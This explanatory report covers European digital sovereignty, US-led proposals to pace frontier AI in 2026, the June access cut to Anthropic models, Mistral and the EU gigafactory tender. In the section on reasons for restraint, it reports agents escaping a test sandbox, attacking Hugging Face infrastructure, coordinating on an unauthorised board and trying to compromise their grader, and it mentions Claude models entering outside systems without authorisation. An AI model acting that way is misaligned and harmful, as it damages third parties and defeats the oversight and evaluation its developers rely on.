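# European digital sovereignty and a halt to frontier AI led by the United States

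## Frontier AI, the calls to slow it and the position of the United States

The European Union wants its own AI models, computing power and AI companies so that it does not depend on American or Chinese suppliers. Some researchers and campaigners want an international agreement to stop the most advanced AI development. Most of the leading developers are American, so the United States would have to lead such an agreement or at least accept it. As of December 2026 it has done neither, though there were a series of proposals that year to slow development, several of them from the developers.

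Frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model can fall behind the frontier when a competitor releases a better one. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write text and code, analyse data and answer questions about law or chemistry. Developers also run these models as agents, programs that pursue a goal over many steps and operate other software with little supervision.

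Training an AI model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, its parameters, until the model predicts its training data well. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) this takes. For the most common designs, it is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the word fragments that make up the training data. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. A single chip performing 10¹⁵ operations a second without a break would need about 380 years, and 10,000 such chips would need about two weeks. Lawmakers like the measure because they can estimate it from the hardware before anyone knows what the finished model can do. However, it is only an indirect measure of ability, because a better training method can produce a more capable model with the same number of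 operations.

Few companies can pay for computing on that scale, which largely explains why so few compete at the frontier. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the newsletter writer Alberto says two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, dominate it, and he thinks the others will struggle to catch up. Nvidia, also American, designs the chips most developers want, and the US government decides through export licences who may buy them. The best Nvidia chip open to Chinese buyers is the second-tier H200, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A company can also use its lead to extend it, because a better model is a better tool for building the next one. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that within four years models went from barely producing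 a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

### Halt, pause and pacing

People who want restraint do not all want the same thing, and newspapers tend to call all of it a "slowdown".

A halt is a binding ban on developing AI beyond a stated limit. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit organisation, has asked in an open letter for such a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental work. The signatories would lift the ban only once scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and the public supported it. *AISN 65 measuring automation and superintelligence* reports over 50,000 signatories. In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts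 and Lawmakers Warn* reports. Draft international agreements differ widely on where to set the limit.

A pause stops an activity for a set time or until some condition holds. *Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, describes a version for AI developers. Each developer tests its models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops the research concerned, and the others stop related research when they learn of it. They resume only after the capability has been analysed and they have adequate safeguards in place. A company can also pause alone, as OpenAI did in the summer of 2026 when it suspended part of its training after a security incident.

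Pacing means slowing frontier development by agreement while training and releases continue. Because all companies slow down together, the one in front can stay in front. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström thinks this is far too little. He compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) recalls having written that pacing amounts to slowing to about 50 km/h when the driver needs to stop the car.

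### Why they want restraint

The worries concern misuse and loss of control. People could misuse a capable model to attack computer networks or make biological weapons. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and they cannot reliably stop it. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors with less and less human involvement, makes both risks worse because capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's understanding of them. Amodei believes that this process began to speed up the whole industry around the summer of 2026.

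A concrete case of loss of control occurred that July, while OpenAI was running about 1,200 agents through ExploitGym, a set of tests of how well AI can exploit software vulnerabilities. The agents escaped from their sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. Hundreds of them attacked the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a briefing by the law firm Holland & Knight. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board and tried to compromise the system grading them. Roughly 95 percent of them ran on an unreleased research model.

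Amodei concedes that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. Extrapolating from the incident, he fears that within 6 to 12 months a swarm with the same bad aims and greater ability could be capable of taking over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and of doing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He gives no calculation for this. There is better evidence for the narrower claim that agents do escape from test environments and that the problem is not limited to one company. Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems without authorisation, and Meta has also disclosed an incident (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

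### From the July letter to the September essay

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, including chief executives and chief scientists, published an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support international work on the "technical and governance tools" needed to control the speed of automated AI development, as quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The number of signatories soon passed 1,200. They asked for the means to slow development rather than for a slowdown itself, and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they did not call for a stop or a pause.

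Companies turn to the government for something they could do themselves because they face what Axios called a prisoner's dilemma in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Every company might prefer that all of them slow down, yet a company that slows down alone loses ground to the rest, so each keeps going. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that week that he had discussed the "need" to slow development.

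Amodei turned the general wish into a plan on 12 September with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He was explicit that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
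2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

American competition law is an obstacle to the second step. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a bare agreement to restrict output is illegal per se, so courts will not weigh the reasons for it. Holland & Knight warn that a collective promise to slow capability development could be illegal per se, however strong the safety reasons. Courts do weigh benefits against harms when a restraint is part of a legitimate joint project, so a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable would be more likely to survive a legal challenge. Amodei therefore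 asked for government mediation or a waiver of the antitrust rules. Lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies wondered whether a waiver would entrench the largest firms, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the proposal within hours (Miller, 2026, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). Altman also promised to let outside evaluators into OpenAI. For people outside the United States, the endorsements matter less than Amodei's argument in the essay that coordinated pacing would buy time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, responded that the real purpose was to hold back China and preserve an American monopoly. The essay also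 set off a separate debate in Europe.

### What Washington agreed to

President Donald Trump rejected the slowdown. Alberto quotes him as saying, "Whoever wins AI wins." According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, he said on 26 September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and claimed that it had a lead of a year or more.

He said this at the close of a summit in Washington with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, which did produce two arrangements on AI. According to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two countries set up a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about incidents. "Super intelligence" in such documents is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, not for the superhuman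 systems that Sanders and Casar want to outlaw. The arrangements oblige the governments to talk, but neither side accepted a limit on what its companies may train. Trump had announced beforehand that he wanted to leave the matter "exactly where it is", adding that China did too. Xi called for AI development to remain always under human control, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*, but he attached no rule to the principle.

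Three days later, on 29 September, Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that monitoring, bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator, and put a board committee in charge of oversight. The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said that the companies should police themselves. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories did not agree on a common testing method and that the government appoints no auditor. The accord comes close to the first of Amodei's three steps. It also partly addresses the second, since the companies agreed to meet regularly to work out safety standards, but it does not limit the rate of progress or the size of the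 models they may train.

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, where China hosted the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. They agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC the next day. The agreement covers how armed forces use AI but does not restrict its development. Bessent said that it was unrelated to the competition between the two countries, and that American developers needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in foreign data centres.

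No government has agreed to halt or even slow frontier AI, and American officials openly state the opposite aim. The interagency Super Intelligence Force that Trump announced on 4 October exists to ensure "that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). At the Shenzhen summit, Trump rejected any form of global regulation that might control or restrain AI, although he said AI had "some bad elements" and called for care, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*.

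The US government does hold back individual models when it sees a security risk. Earlier in the year, Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers, as Fortune (2026) reported. This is arguably the more instructive precedent for Europe, which relies on American models, because it shows that the US government can already interrupt the supply of a frontier model without a treaty or a halt.

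### The position in December 2026

On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and instead outlined a law for frontier companies. Among other things, developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help build the next one. He prefers capability thresholds to caps on compute, and regulators would block models that pass a threshold without matching gains in safety. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he proposes no values for the thresholds and wants to keep export controls on chips. Anthropic has delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks and will observe a 14-day waiting period as an experiment. Häggström now thinks his 50 km/h was too generous and 85 would be closer. If the level he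 fears is six model generations away, as he assumes for the sake of argument, these 14-day waits would add 84 days in total.

A law along the lines Amodei proposes may have a better chance of passing in the new Congress, which will have a Democratic majority, but Trump can veto it, as Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* points out.

The next international date is the summit of the G20, the group of large economies that includes the EU. The leaders will meet on 14 and 15 December at Trump National Doral, a resort near Miami that the president's family owns, according to WLRN's *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (2026). Trump and Xi have both said they will attend. AI is on the agenda, mainly as a source of growth, and nothing in the preparations points towards a halt. The American presidency of the G20 has cut its sixteen working groups to four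 tracks and made innovation in AI one of three main themes, according to NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda*. A White House official said in September that Washington would press the other members not to create new bodies to oversee AI, according to Stan's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (2026).

But positions have changed quickly. In 2023 Amodei thought that slowing down made little sense, and three years later he was asking the government to help him do it. Another incident on the scale of July's, or a worse one, could change Washington's position too. If the United States then led a halt, how would that affect Europe's aims?

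## What European digital sovereignty means

European governments use the word "sovereignty" for several aims at once. The closest thing to an official definition is in the *Declaration for European Digital Sovereignty* (2025), which all the member states adopted ahead of a summit in Berlin on 18 November 2025. The Declaration defines digital sovereignty as the ability of the EU and its members "to act autonomously and to freely choose their own solutions" while working with partners elsewhere when possible. This includes making and enforcing their own laws. The member states add that they want neither isolation nor protectionism. The Declaration is a political commitment and has no legal force of its own.

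Austria, which had proposed the text, wrote in a note to the other governments that the goal was for Europeans to be able to decide about the use, governance and development of digital systems "without undue reliance on external actors" (Council of the EU, *Declaration for European Digital Sovereignty*, 2025). The word "undue" is vague enough that a government could buy all its AI from American companies and still claim to have chosen freely, as long as it had other suppliers to choose from.

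Seven months later, the European Commission, the EU's executive, set a more demanding standard in *European Tech Sovereignty, accompanied by an EU Open Source Strategy* (2026). It defined technological sovereignty as the ability to "develop, control and scale" the technologies that Europe's economy, security and society depend on. The Commission says this requires European industrial capacity at every step of the supply chain, a wider choice of foreign suppliers, control over critical data, and a leading role in setting technical standards. Europe would therefore have to produce technology as well as choose it. It now relies on non-EU suppliers for more than 80 percent of its digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property.

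Strategic autonomy is the broader idea that the EU should be able to act without depending on other powers in essential matters, digital or not. The Commission uses the term without defining it. It usually adds the word "open" and then proposes building more capacity at home, making it easy for customers to switch suppliers, and managing the remaining dependence through trade with countries it trusts.

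### Four aims behind one word

For AI, "sovereignty" can be divided into four aims with different requirements. Only one of them always requires a European frontier lab, meaning a company or institute in Europe that develops frontier AI.

| Aim | What it takes | Does it need a European frontier lab? |
|---|---|---|
| Legal control over AI used in Europe | Laws, regulators and a market that suppliers do not want to lose | No |
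| Assured access to good models | Suppliers or stored models that no foreign government can switch off | Only if "good" means as good as the best |
| Ownership of infrastructure | European data centres, cloud companies and preferably chips | No |
| Ability to build frontier models | Capital, computing power and researchers | Yes |

The EU already has a good deal of legal control. Its AI Act binds foreign companies that sell in Europe, and Brookings' *Making the case for a third AI technology stack* (2025) notes that American technology companies have signed the accompanying Code of Practice. They signed because they want European customers, and a European lab would not add to that leverage. But European law does not stop other governments' laws from applying to the same services. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, US law enforcement can compel American providers to hand over data they store abroad.

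A hospital or an engineering firm that needs access to AI has little reason to care who trained a model, as long as the model works and will still be available next year. It can protect its access by using several suppliers, or by keeping a copy of an open-weight model, whose developer has published the trained parameters so that anyone with the hardware can run it. Nobody can recall a copy already on a European server, but the developer can withhold the next version. In Jahangir's *Is Europe Getting AI Wrong?* (2026), the AI governance researcher Maximilian Negele says that China has begun to restrict access to some of its open models. A mixture of these precautions is probably enough for most customers, but they all fail for work that only the very best models can do if every such model comes from the same country.

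Europe has lost the most ground in ownership of infrastructure. European providers' share of the EU cloud market fell from 29 percent in 2017 to 15 percent in 2022 and has stayed there, while three American companies hold more than 70 percent, according to the European Commission. The EU makes only about a tenth of the world's semiconductors. In June 2026 the Commission proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act with four levels of "sovereignty assurance" for cloud services. The level would depend on who controls the software and its supply chain, where the provider processes AI data, where its equipment and staff are, and how secure the service is. Public bodies would have to work out which level each use needs.

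None of that requires anyone in Europe to train a frontier model, and a company can own its models without owning the infrastructure they run on. DeepL, a translation company in Cologne, trained and ran its own models on European computers, but recently signed an agreement with Amazon's cloud business, AWS. Frederike Kaltheuner, an adviser to the AI Now Institute, told Jahangir that AWS was the best choice for a company with customers all over the world, though people had taken the agreement as a lack of commitment to Europe.

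Europe would need its own lab to build frontier models, but even a lab would not make it fully independent. Brookings considers complete AI sovereignty unrealistic for any country, including the United States. Nvidia relies on the Taiwanese company TSMC to make its chips, and TSMC relies on the Dutch company ASML for the machines that make them. A European lab that trains on Nvidia chips would be vulnerable because Washington could restrict their export. Brookings therefore recommends that Europe control the parts of the supply chain where it is already strong and use them to bargain for the rest.

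The distinction matters for a halt because a ban on training above some limit would directly undermine the fourth aim but barely affect the first. Its effect on access is harder to predict, but Europe did lose access briefly and involuntarily in June 2026.

### The access cut of June 2026

On 12 June the US government, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5, a version of its Mythos model with added safeguards. The order applied even to foreign nationals who were in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI whom Anthropic had recently hired, was among the employees affected. *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty* (Sevenard and Cook, 2026) reports that the New York Times called the order "unusually expansive". The order led to the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which lasted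 several weeks.

Negele suspects two motives: a real fear that users could get round the model's safeguards with a particular technique, and a wish to teach Anthropic a lesson after its long-running conflict with the administration. He is judging from the outside and may be wrong about the second motive. If he is right, European customers lost a product partly because of a quarrel they had no part in. That is worse for them than a security restriction, since they could have done nothing to prevent it.

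A decision made in the United States restored access, just as an earlier one had ended it. Arthur Mensch, the head of the French AI company Mistral, complained in a column for Le Monde that the decision "wasn't taken in Europe, nor for Europeans", as quoted in ITPro's *Europe must invest in its own AI companies*. He added that nobody had asked Europeans for their opinion.

The Commission first sought to work out what the order meant in practice, and Amodei attended a working lunch with the G7 leaders. The Commission responded more fully on 7 July with its Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence. The plan concedes that companies develop frontier AI chiefly outside the EU and that opaque processes often determine who gets it. It concludes that Europe must develop "its own sovereign general-purpose frontier AI capabilities", at a cost of hundreds of billions of euros that public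 money can cover only in part. It also announces a "European Blueprint" for access to advanced AI, with contingency measures in case a provider or a foreign authority restricts or withdraws a model. Sevenard and Cook take these measures as a sign that Brussels now expects access to be cut again.

Only two of the four aims would have helped much in June. Legal control would not have helped at all, because the EU could regulate Fable 5 while it was on sale but could not keep it on sale against an order from Washington. European data centres would have been little better, because Fable 5 is a closed model and only Anthropic can authorise its use. But a company that ran an open-weight model on its own servers could have continued without interruption, and one with contracts with two suppliers could have moved its work to the other.

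A European frontier lab would have been the best protection, provided its model was a real substitute. But Sevenard and Cook set a lower standard for success, which is enough European capability that a cut-off from outside would not bring industry, defence and research "grinding to a halt". Such a fallback can be much weaker than the best American model. The events of June are strong evidence that Europe needs one, but weaker evidence that it needs to match OpenAI and Anthropic, since access came back after weeks and an older or slightly worse model can fill a gap of that length.

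### "Europe 2031" and its critics

The day before the order, eight people from research, investment and think tanks published "Europe 2031", a story in which Europe loses access to American frontier models in 2029. Negele, one of the eight, says they wrote it in their free time, without funding, because their papers and briefings had changed little.

The story is told through conversations between Caroline, a young policy officer at the Commission, and a friend who has moved to Silicon Valley to start a company. The events are real up to the middle of 2026 and invented after that. By 2031, the European economy is hollowed out, American and Chinese buyers are making offers for its industry, and a fictional American AI company is worth more than all listed European companies combined. In the end, Caroline emigrates to the United States.

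Washington's order made the story famous and fulfilled one of its predictions three years early, but the rest of the plot does not follow from the order. The real suspension ended after a few weeks, while Europe in the story never recovers from its dependence. Losing one company's models for that long could not show whether a lead at the frontier becomes decisive for a whole economy.

Negele distinguishes competitiveness, which is how much value an economy creates, from sovereignty, which is whether somebody else can "pull the rug from under you", however well the economy is doing. He thinks Europe should have about 15 percent of the world's computing power on its soil by 2031, and that American companies should be allowed to build it if European ones will not. If Washington then restricted access to models again, Europe could threaten to shut those data centres down. Of the four aims, Negele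 wants assured access, and he would get it by having the infrastructure in Europe, without needing a European owner or lab.

Kaltheuner shares his worry about dependence but thinks his remedy would make Europe more dependent. She calculates that reaching 15 percent would add as much electricity demand as all of Germany consumed in 2024, when Europeans are already fighting over energy prices and new data centres. She also doubts that the threat would work, because the current US administration has made decisions that hurt its own economy and so might not give way to economic pressure. European companies would also be running their own work in the same data centres, so the threat would be credible only if the Americans needed that capacity more than those companies did.

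Her broader objection is that "Europe 2031" is a single scenario that depends on several assumptions holding at once: larger models keep getting better, the best model stays far ahead of the rest, most of the economic value arises at the frontier, and all of this happens within a few years. Any of these could be false. If several models become more or less interchangeable, customers will buy on price and Europe can choose among suppliers. She also thinks the low prices of frontier models are misleading, because the companies subsidise them heavily. Once customers pay the full cost, many may find that a smaller model is good enough.

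However, Kaltheuner also counts it as a loss of sovereignty when most of the money goes abroad, even if nobody ever switches anything off. Lovable, a European start-up for building software with AI, relies on Anthropic's models and mainly on Google's cloud, and both suppliers want to enter Lovable's market. If European companies simply use more AI of this kind, they become more dependent, which is also the weakness of the policy von der Leyen adopted in September.

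### Build or use?

The July plan seemed to have settled that Europe should build frontier AI, but two months later the Commission's leadership sounded much less sure. On 4 September Jim Hagemann Snabe, the chairman of Siemens and the Commission's envoy for industrial AI, addressed all 27 commissioners at a seminar. He told them to care less about winning the race to build AI and more about using it to raise productivity, according to two officials cited by the Armenian site mitk.am. In mid-September, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said in her State of the Union speech that Europeans did not have to develop frontier technology to get the most out of it.

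They have a case. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that only 20 percent of European companies used AI at the end of 2025, from 42 percent in Denmark down to 5.2 percent in Romania. Among large companies the share was 55 percent, and among small ones 17 percent. Companies that had considered AI and decided against it mostly blamed a lack of expertise, and another model would not solve that. (Von der Leyen later gave a figure of 37 percent for 2025, so the surveys presumably define "using AI" differently.)

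Max Junestrand runs Legora, a Swedish company worth €6 billion that sells AI tools to law firms. He told mitk.am that trying to build a competitive European frontier lab now looked like wishful thinking, and that Europe should think more about how it uses the technology. When asked, he agreed that having no access to the American models that can find and exploit software vulnerabilities was undoubtedly a competitive disadvantage. A strategy that puts using AI ahead of building it therefore still depends on someone continuing to supply the models.

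Mensch has made this his main argument. DCNews reports that at a digital summit in Berlin in early November, he called it a trap to concentrate on industrial AI and leave frontier models to the United States and China. He argued that the models will run the factories and help design better systems, and that Europe cannot assume it will always be allowed to use the strongest foreign ones. In his Le Monde column, he also attacked the comparison with the internet, where Europeans could build businesses on technology that others had developed. The internet rests on open protocols that nobody owns, whereas the owner of a closed AI model can raise the price, withdraw a version or cut off access without notice.

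He has a commercial interest, since a European policy of building frontier models would benefit his company more than any other. His business also shows that building models and using them are less opposed than people in the debate suggest. Mistral works with Airbus and ASML, and manufacturing is its largest market.

Some European customers are unwilling to wait for a better European model. Ecosia, a search engine based in Berlin, dropped Mistral's models because of their performance and switched to open models, some of them Chinese. Its founder, Christian Kroll, also doubted Mistral's sovereignty because it has non-European investors. He says the switch to Chinese models halved his costs and improved the results. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, insists that customers do not have to give up competitiveness or quality for sovereignty, but Ecosia evidently did not find this to be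 true of Mistral's models.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, denied in an interview reported by mitk.am that Europe had given up on frontier AI. She said Europe was now speeding up work on its own systems because complete dependence on other countries was risky, and that the main obstacle was a shortage of computing power. Her position is compatible with von der Leyen's speech, since Europe can benefit from technology developed elsewhere and still want to develop its own. But in these statements the two officials set different priorities for the same limited money.

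The German government has gone furthest. In early November it presented a plan to make Germany a "sovereign AI nation" by 2030. Industrial AI is one of its main goals, as it is for Snabe, but under the plan Germany should also help set up at least three European frontier labs by then. Having three labs would keep Europe from simply replacing its dependence on Anthropic or OpenAI with dependence on Mistral. Mensch welcomed the ambition and said that only a European strategy could achieve it. He argued that Europe has the talent but lacks capital and computing power.

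Much of this dispute depends on how likely another access cut is and how long it would last. If cuts last for weeks, it makes sense to spend most of the money on adoption and keep some open models in reserve. If one could last for years, the reserve would become outdated while foreign competitors moved ahead, and the case for European labs would be much stronger. Nobody in the dispute has estimated either the probability or the duration, and the single case in June provides little evidence for doing so.

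### From Dublin to the budget summit

The leaders of the 27 member states held their first summit on AI, an informal meeting, in Dublin on 13 November. Nobody expected major decisions. They invited two guests, Mensch and Geoffrey Hinton. Mensch told them that Europe had the technology and the people to lead the race and now needed speed, money and close coordination, according to an AFP report carried by Boursorama (2026). Hinton, who received the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, had left Google in 2023 with a warning about profound risks to humanity.

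According to Infocom, the preparatory note for the meeting lists Europe's dependence on non-European suppliers for computing power, advanced models, semiconductors, cloud services and AI software. Von der Leyen said technological sovereignty would require "at least" €500 billion of investment and promised an ambitious financing proposal for the next summit, later that month. About €30 billion is to be invested in seven AI gigafactories, which are very large data centres funded partly with public money.

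Estonia and Finland asked for a joint EU arrangement to respond to serious AI incidents. Their proposal would not restrict AI development. Estonia's prime minister, Kristen Michal, had said before the meeting that Europe must invest in new technologies and not shrink from them. António Costa, who chairs the European Council (the leaders' regular meetings), said that the EU's experience with the AI Act could help it shape international standards through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. The leaders will return to AI on 5 February 2027 at Alden Biesen in Belgium.

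The €500 billion figure is an estimate of what Europe needs, and nobody has committed that sum. The Commission's plans from June total about €422 billion for chips, data centres, cloud, AI and open-source software. Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* points out that these plans are also mostly targets for money the EU hopes to mobilise, with public funds used to attract private investors.

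On 25 November, the day before the next summit, Virkkunen announced a Sovereign Tech Equity Fund. It would buy stakes in European technology companies, including AI and quantum computing firms, so they can grow without moving abroad. Its target is €50 billion, a tenth of von der Leyen's estimate, and Virkkunen called this a "sufficient starting point", according to WAM's *EU plans €50 billion investment in AI, quantum computing* (2026). The EU, the member states, the European Investment Bank and private investors are to provide the money. The plan is still at an early stage and depends on the EU's next seven-year budget, according to TechCentral.ie's *EU plans to set up €50bn fund to support European tech companies*.

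The European Council of 26 and 27 November then failed to agree on that budget. Its agenda covered the budget, financing for Ukraine and appointments to the European Central Bank, with no separate item for technology. Costa had proposed €1,582 billion for 2028 to 2034, about a tenth less than the Commission's original plan. Spending on competitiveness, which includes the main EU fund for technology, would still rise by 120 percent from the current budget, according to Prompt Media's *Liderii UE nu au ajuns la un acord privind bugetul multianual 2028-2034* (2026). Some governments wanted further cuts, most opposed them, and a large majority refused to take anything from agriculture or from the funds for poorer regions. If those two areas are protected and the total shrinks again, competitiveness is one of the few places left to cut. The leaders cancelled the second day of talks and made no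 decision on the equity fund.

A week later, at a meeting in Paris hosted by the French president, Emmanuel Macron, and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, eight large European companies pledged to speed up AI development in Europe. Mistral and ASML said they would build computing infrastructure to train and run advanced models. Von der Leyen told the meeting that the United States and China had both restricted access to leading technologies over the past year, and asked investors to concentrate on the areas where dependence is most dangerous. Some 80 other companies presented about 30 projects worth a little over €3 billion in total, according to CursDeGuvernare's *8 companii europene din Franța, Germania și Țările de Jos*.

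The leaders will resume the budget talks in Brussels on 17 and 18 December. Any agreement has to be unanimous, and Costa wants one by the end of the year so that the new budget can start on time in January 2028. Even then, the budget's technology funding would arrive only two years before Germany's target date for having three European frontier labs.

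## How far Europe is from having its own frontier AI

Europe's distance from the frontier matters because a halt would either preserve it or give Europe time to reduce it. Mistral, the European company closest to the frontier, released its largest model in November 2026. The EU wants up to seven AI gigafactories, but it has postponed the deadline for bids several times and nobody has started building.

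### Mistral and its models

The new model has 1.05 trillion parameters and went on general release on 5 November, according to Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* (2026). It is an open-weight model that accepts images and text and can take in a million tokens at once. Mistral charges $0.70 per million input tokens and $2.10 per million output tokens.

Large 4 is a "mixture of experts", so only 52 billion of its parameters are active at a time. Most of the parameters sit in separate blocks, called experts, and the model selects a few of these for each token. Mistral AI's *Mistral Small 4* describes a smaller model that has 128 experts and uses four per token. This design lets a model store a great deal while needing about as much compute to train and run as a far smaller one. If Mistral trained Large 4 on 15 trillion tokens (a guess, for illustration), the usual formula gives 6 × (5.2 × 10¹⁰) ×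 (1.5 × 10¹³), or about 4.7 × 10²⁴ operations. Training would have needed twenty times as many if every parameter had been active.

The previous model in the series, Large 3, had 675 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active, according to Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025). In eleven months, the total grew by 56 percent and the active part by 27 percent, but parameter counts are a weak measure of how good a model is. Mistral calls Large 4 "state-of-the-art", and it placed Large 3 among the leading open-source models, a group that excludes the closed models of OpenAI and Anthropic. Ecosia's switch to other open models shows that at least one customer preferred those to Mistral's.

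Mistral trained Large 3 on about 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips, according to The Decoder's *Paris-based Mistral releases Large 3, a major new open-source AI model*. Elon Musk's xAI had announced a cluster of 100,000 comparable chips in Memphis in September 2024, over a year earlier. Mistral deserves credit for what it achieved with about a thirtieth of the chips. But a customer choosing between two models doesn't care how few chips their developers used, and American companies can copy an efficient method and run it on more chips.

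The Italian company Domyn leads a consortium called EUROPA, the second European attempt at a large open model, which is to have more than 400 billion parameters. That is well under half the total of Large 4, but if all 400 billion were active, each token would take nearly eight times as much computing as in Large 4.

### What a gigafactory is supposed to be

Von der Leyen announced the gigafactories in February 2025. An informal call for expressions of interest drew 77 proposals, according to ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*, and the formal tender opened on 30 July 2026. The tender was more than half a year late, and planned public funding had by then fallen from €20 billion to €10 billion, as e15's *Evropský sen o AI gigatovárnách vázne na papírování* reports.

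The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, the EU body that buys and runs supercomputers with the member states, manages the tender for the gigafactories. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) divide them into medium and large sites, each built in two phases. EuroHPC measures their size in "H100-equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would deliver the same performance. Europe's most powerful AI installation so far, the JUPITER supercomputer in Germany, has about 24,000 H100-equivalents.

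| | Medium sites | Large sites |
|---|---|---|
| Number of projects | Up to 4 | Up to 3 |
| Minimum size, phase 1 | 25,000 H100-equivalents | 40,000 H100-equivalents |
| Minimum size, phase 2 | 75,000 H100-equivalents | 100,000 H100-equivalents |
| EU money per project, phase 1 | €100 million | €200 million |
| EU money per project, phase 2 | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |

If EuroHPC finds seven suitable projects, together they would have at least 220,000 H100-equivalents after the first phase and 600,000 after the second. Only the large sites have to reach 100,000 chips, and only in the second phase, though some press coverage gave the impression that every site would start with that many.

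A project goes through these steps:

1. Companies, public bodies and investors form a consortium and submit a bid covering both phases.
2. EuroHPC and independent experts score the bids and rank them. The Commission expects to choose the winners in early 2027.
3. Each winning consortium signs a framework contract and then has at most 18 months to get the first phase running.
4. Once it is running, the EU and the participating states pay for computing time over five years.
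5. If more EU money becomes available, the consortium has up to 12 months to expand the site to full size.

In July the Commission was aiming to have sites running by mid-2028, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train next-generation AI technologies* (2026). A consortium that signed a contract in mid-2027 would have until the end of 2028.

### Who pays

Of the planned €30 billion, €10 billion would be public money and the rest private. The EU and the states provide the public share by buying computing time, which they pay for only once the machines are running. The consortium therefore has to raise the money for construction first, though a public contract can help it borrow.

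The EU may pay at most 17 percent of what a consortium spends on its computing equipment. The participating states must at least match the EU's contribution, which brings the public share to 34 percent of that cost. The specifications count processors, storage, networking equipment, racks, the cooling of the hardware and the software needed to run it as computing equipment. The consortium has to pay for the building, general utilities, site preparation and all running costs, including staff and electricity. Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*, which relays a report from another outlet, goes too far in saying that the public money covers only the chips, but it is right that the public share of the full cost is well below a third.

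The 17 percent limit also makes the largest sums hard to reach. To receive the full €1 billion of EU money, a large site would have to spend about €5.9 billion on computing equipment alone. EuroHPC estimates that a whole gigafactory would cost at least €4–5 billion. A consortium that spends €4 billion on equipment could get at most €680 million from the EU and the same amount from the states under the matching rule.

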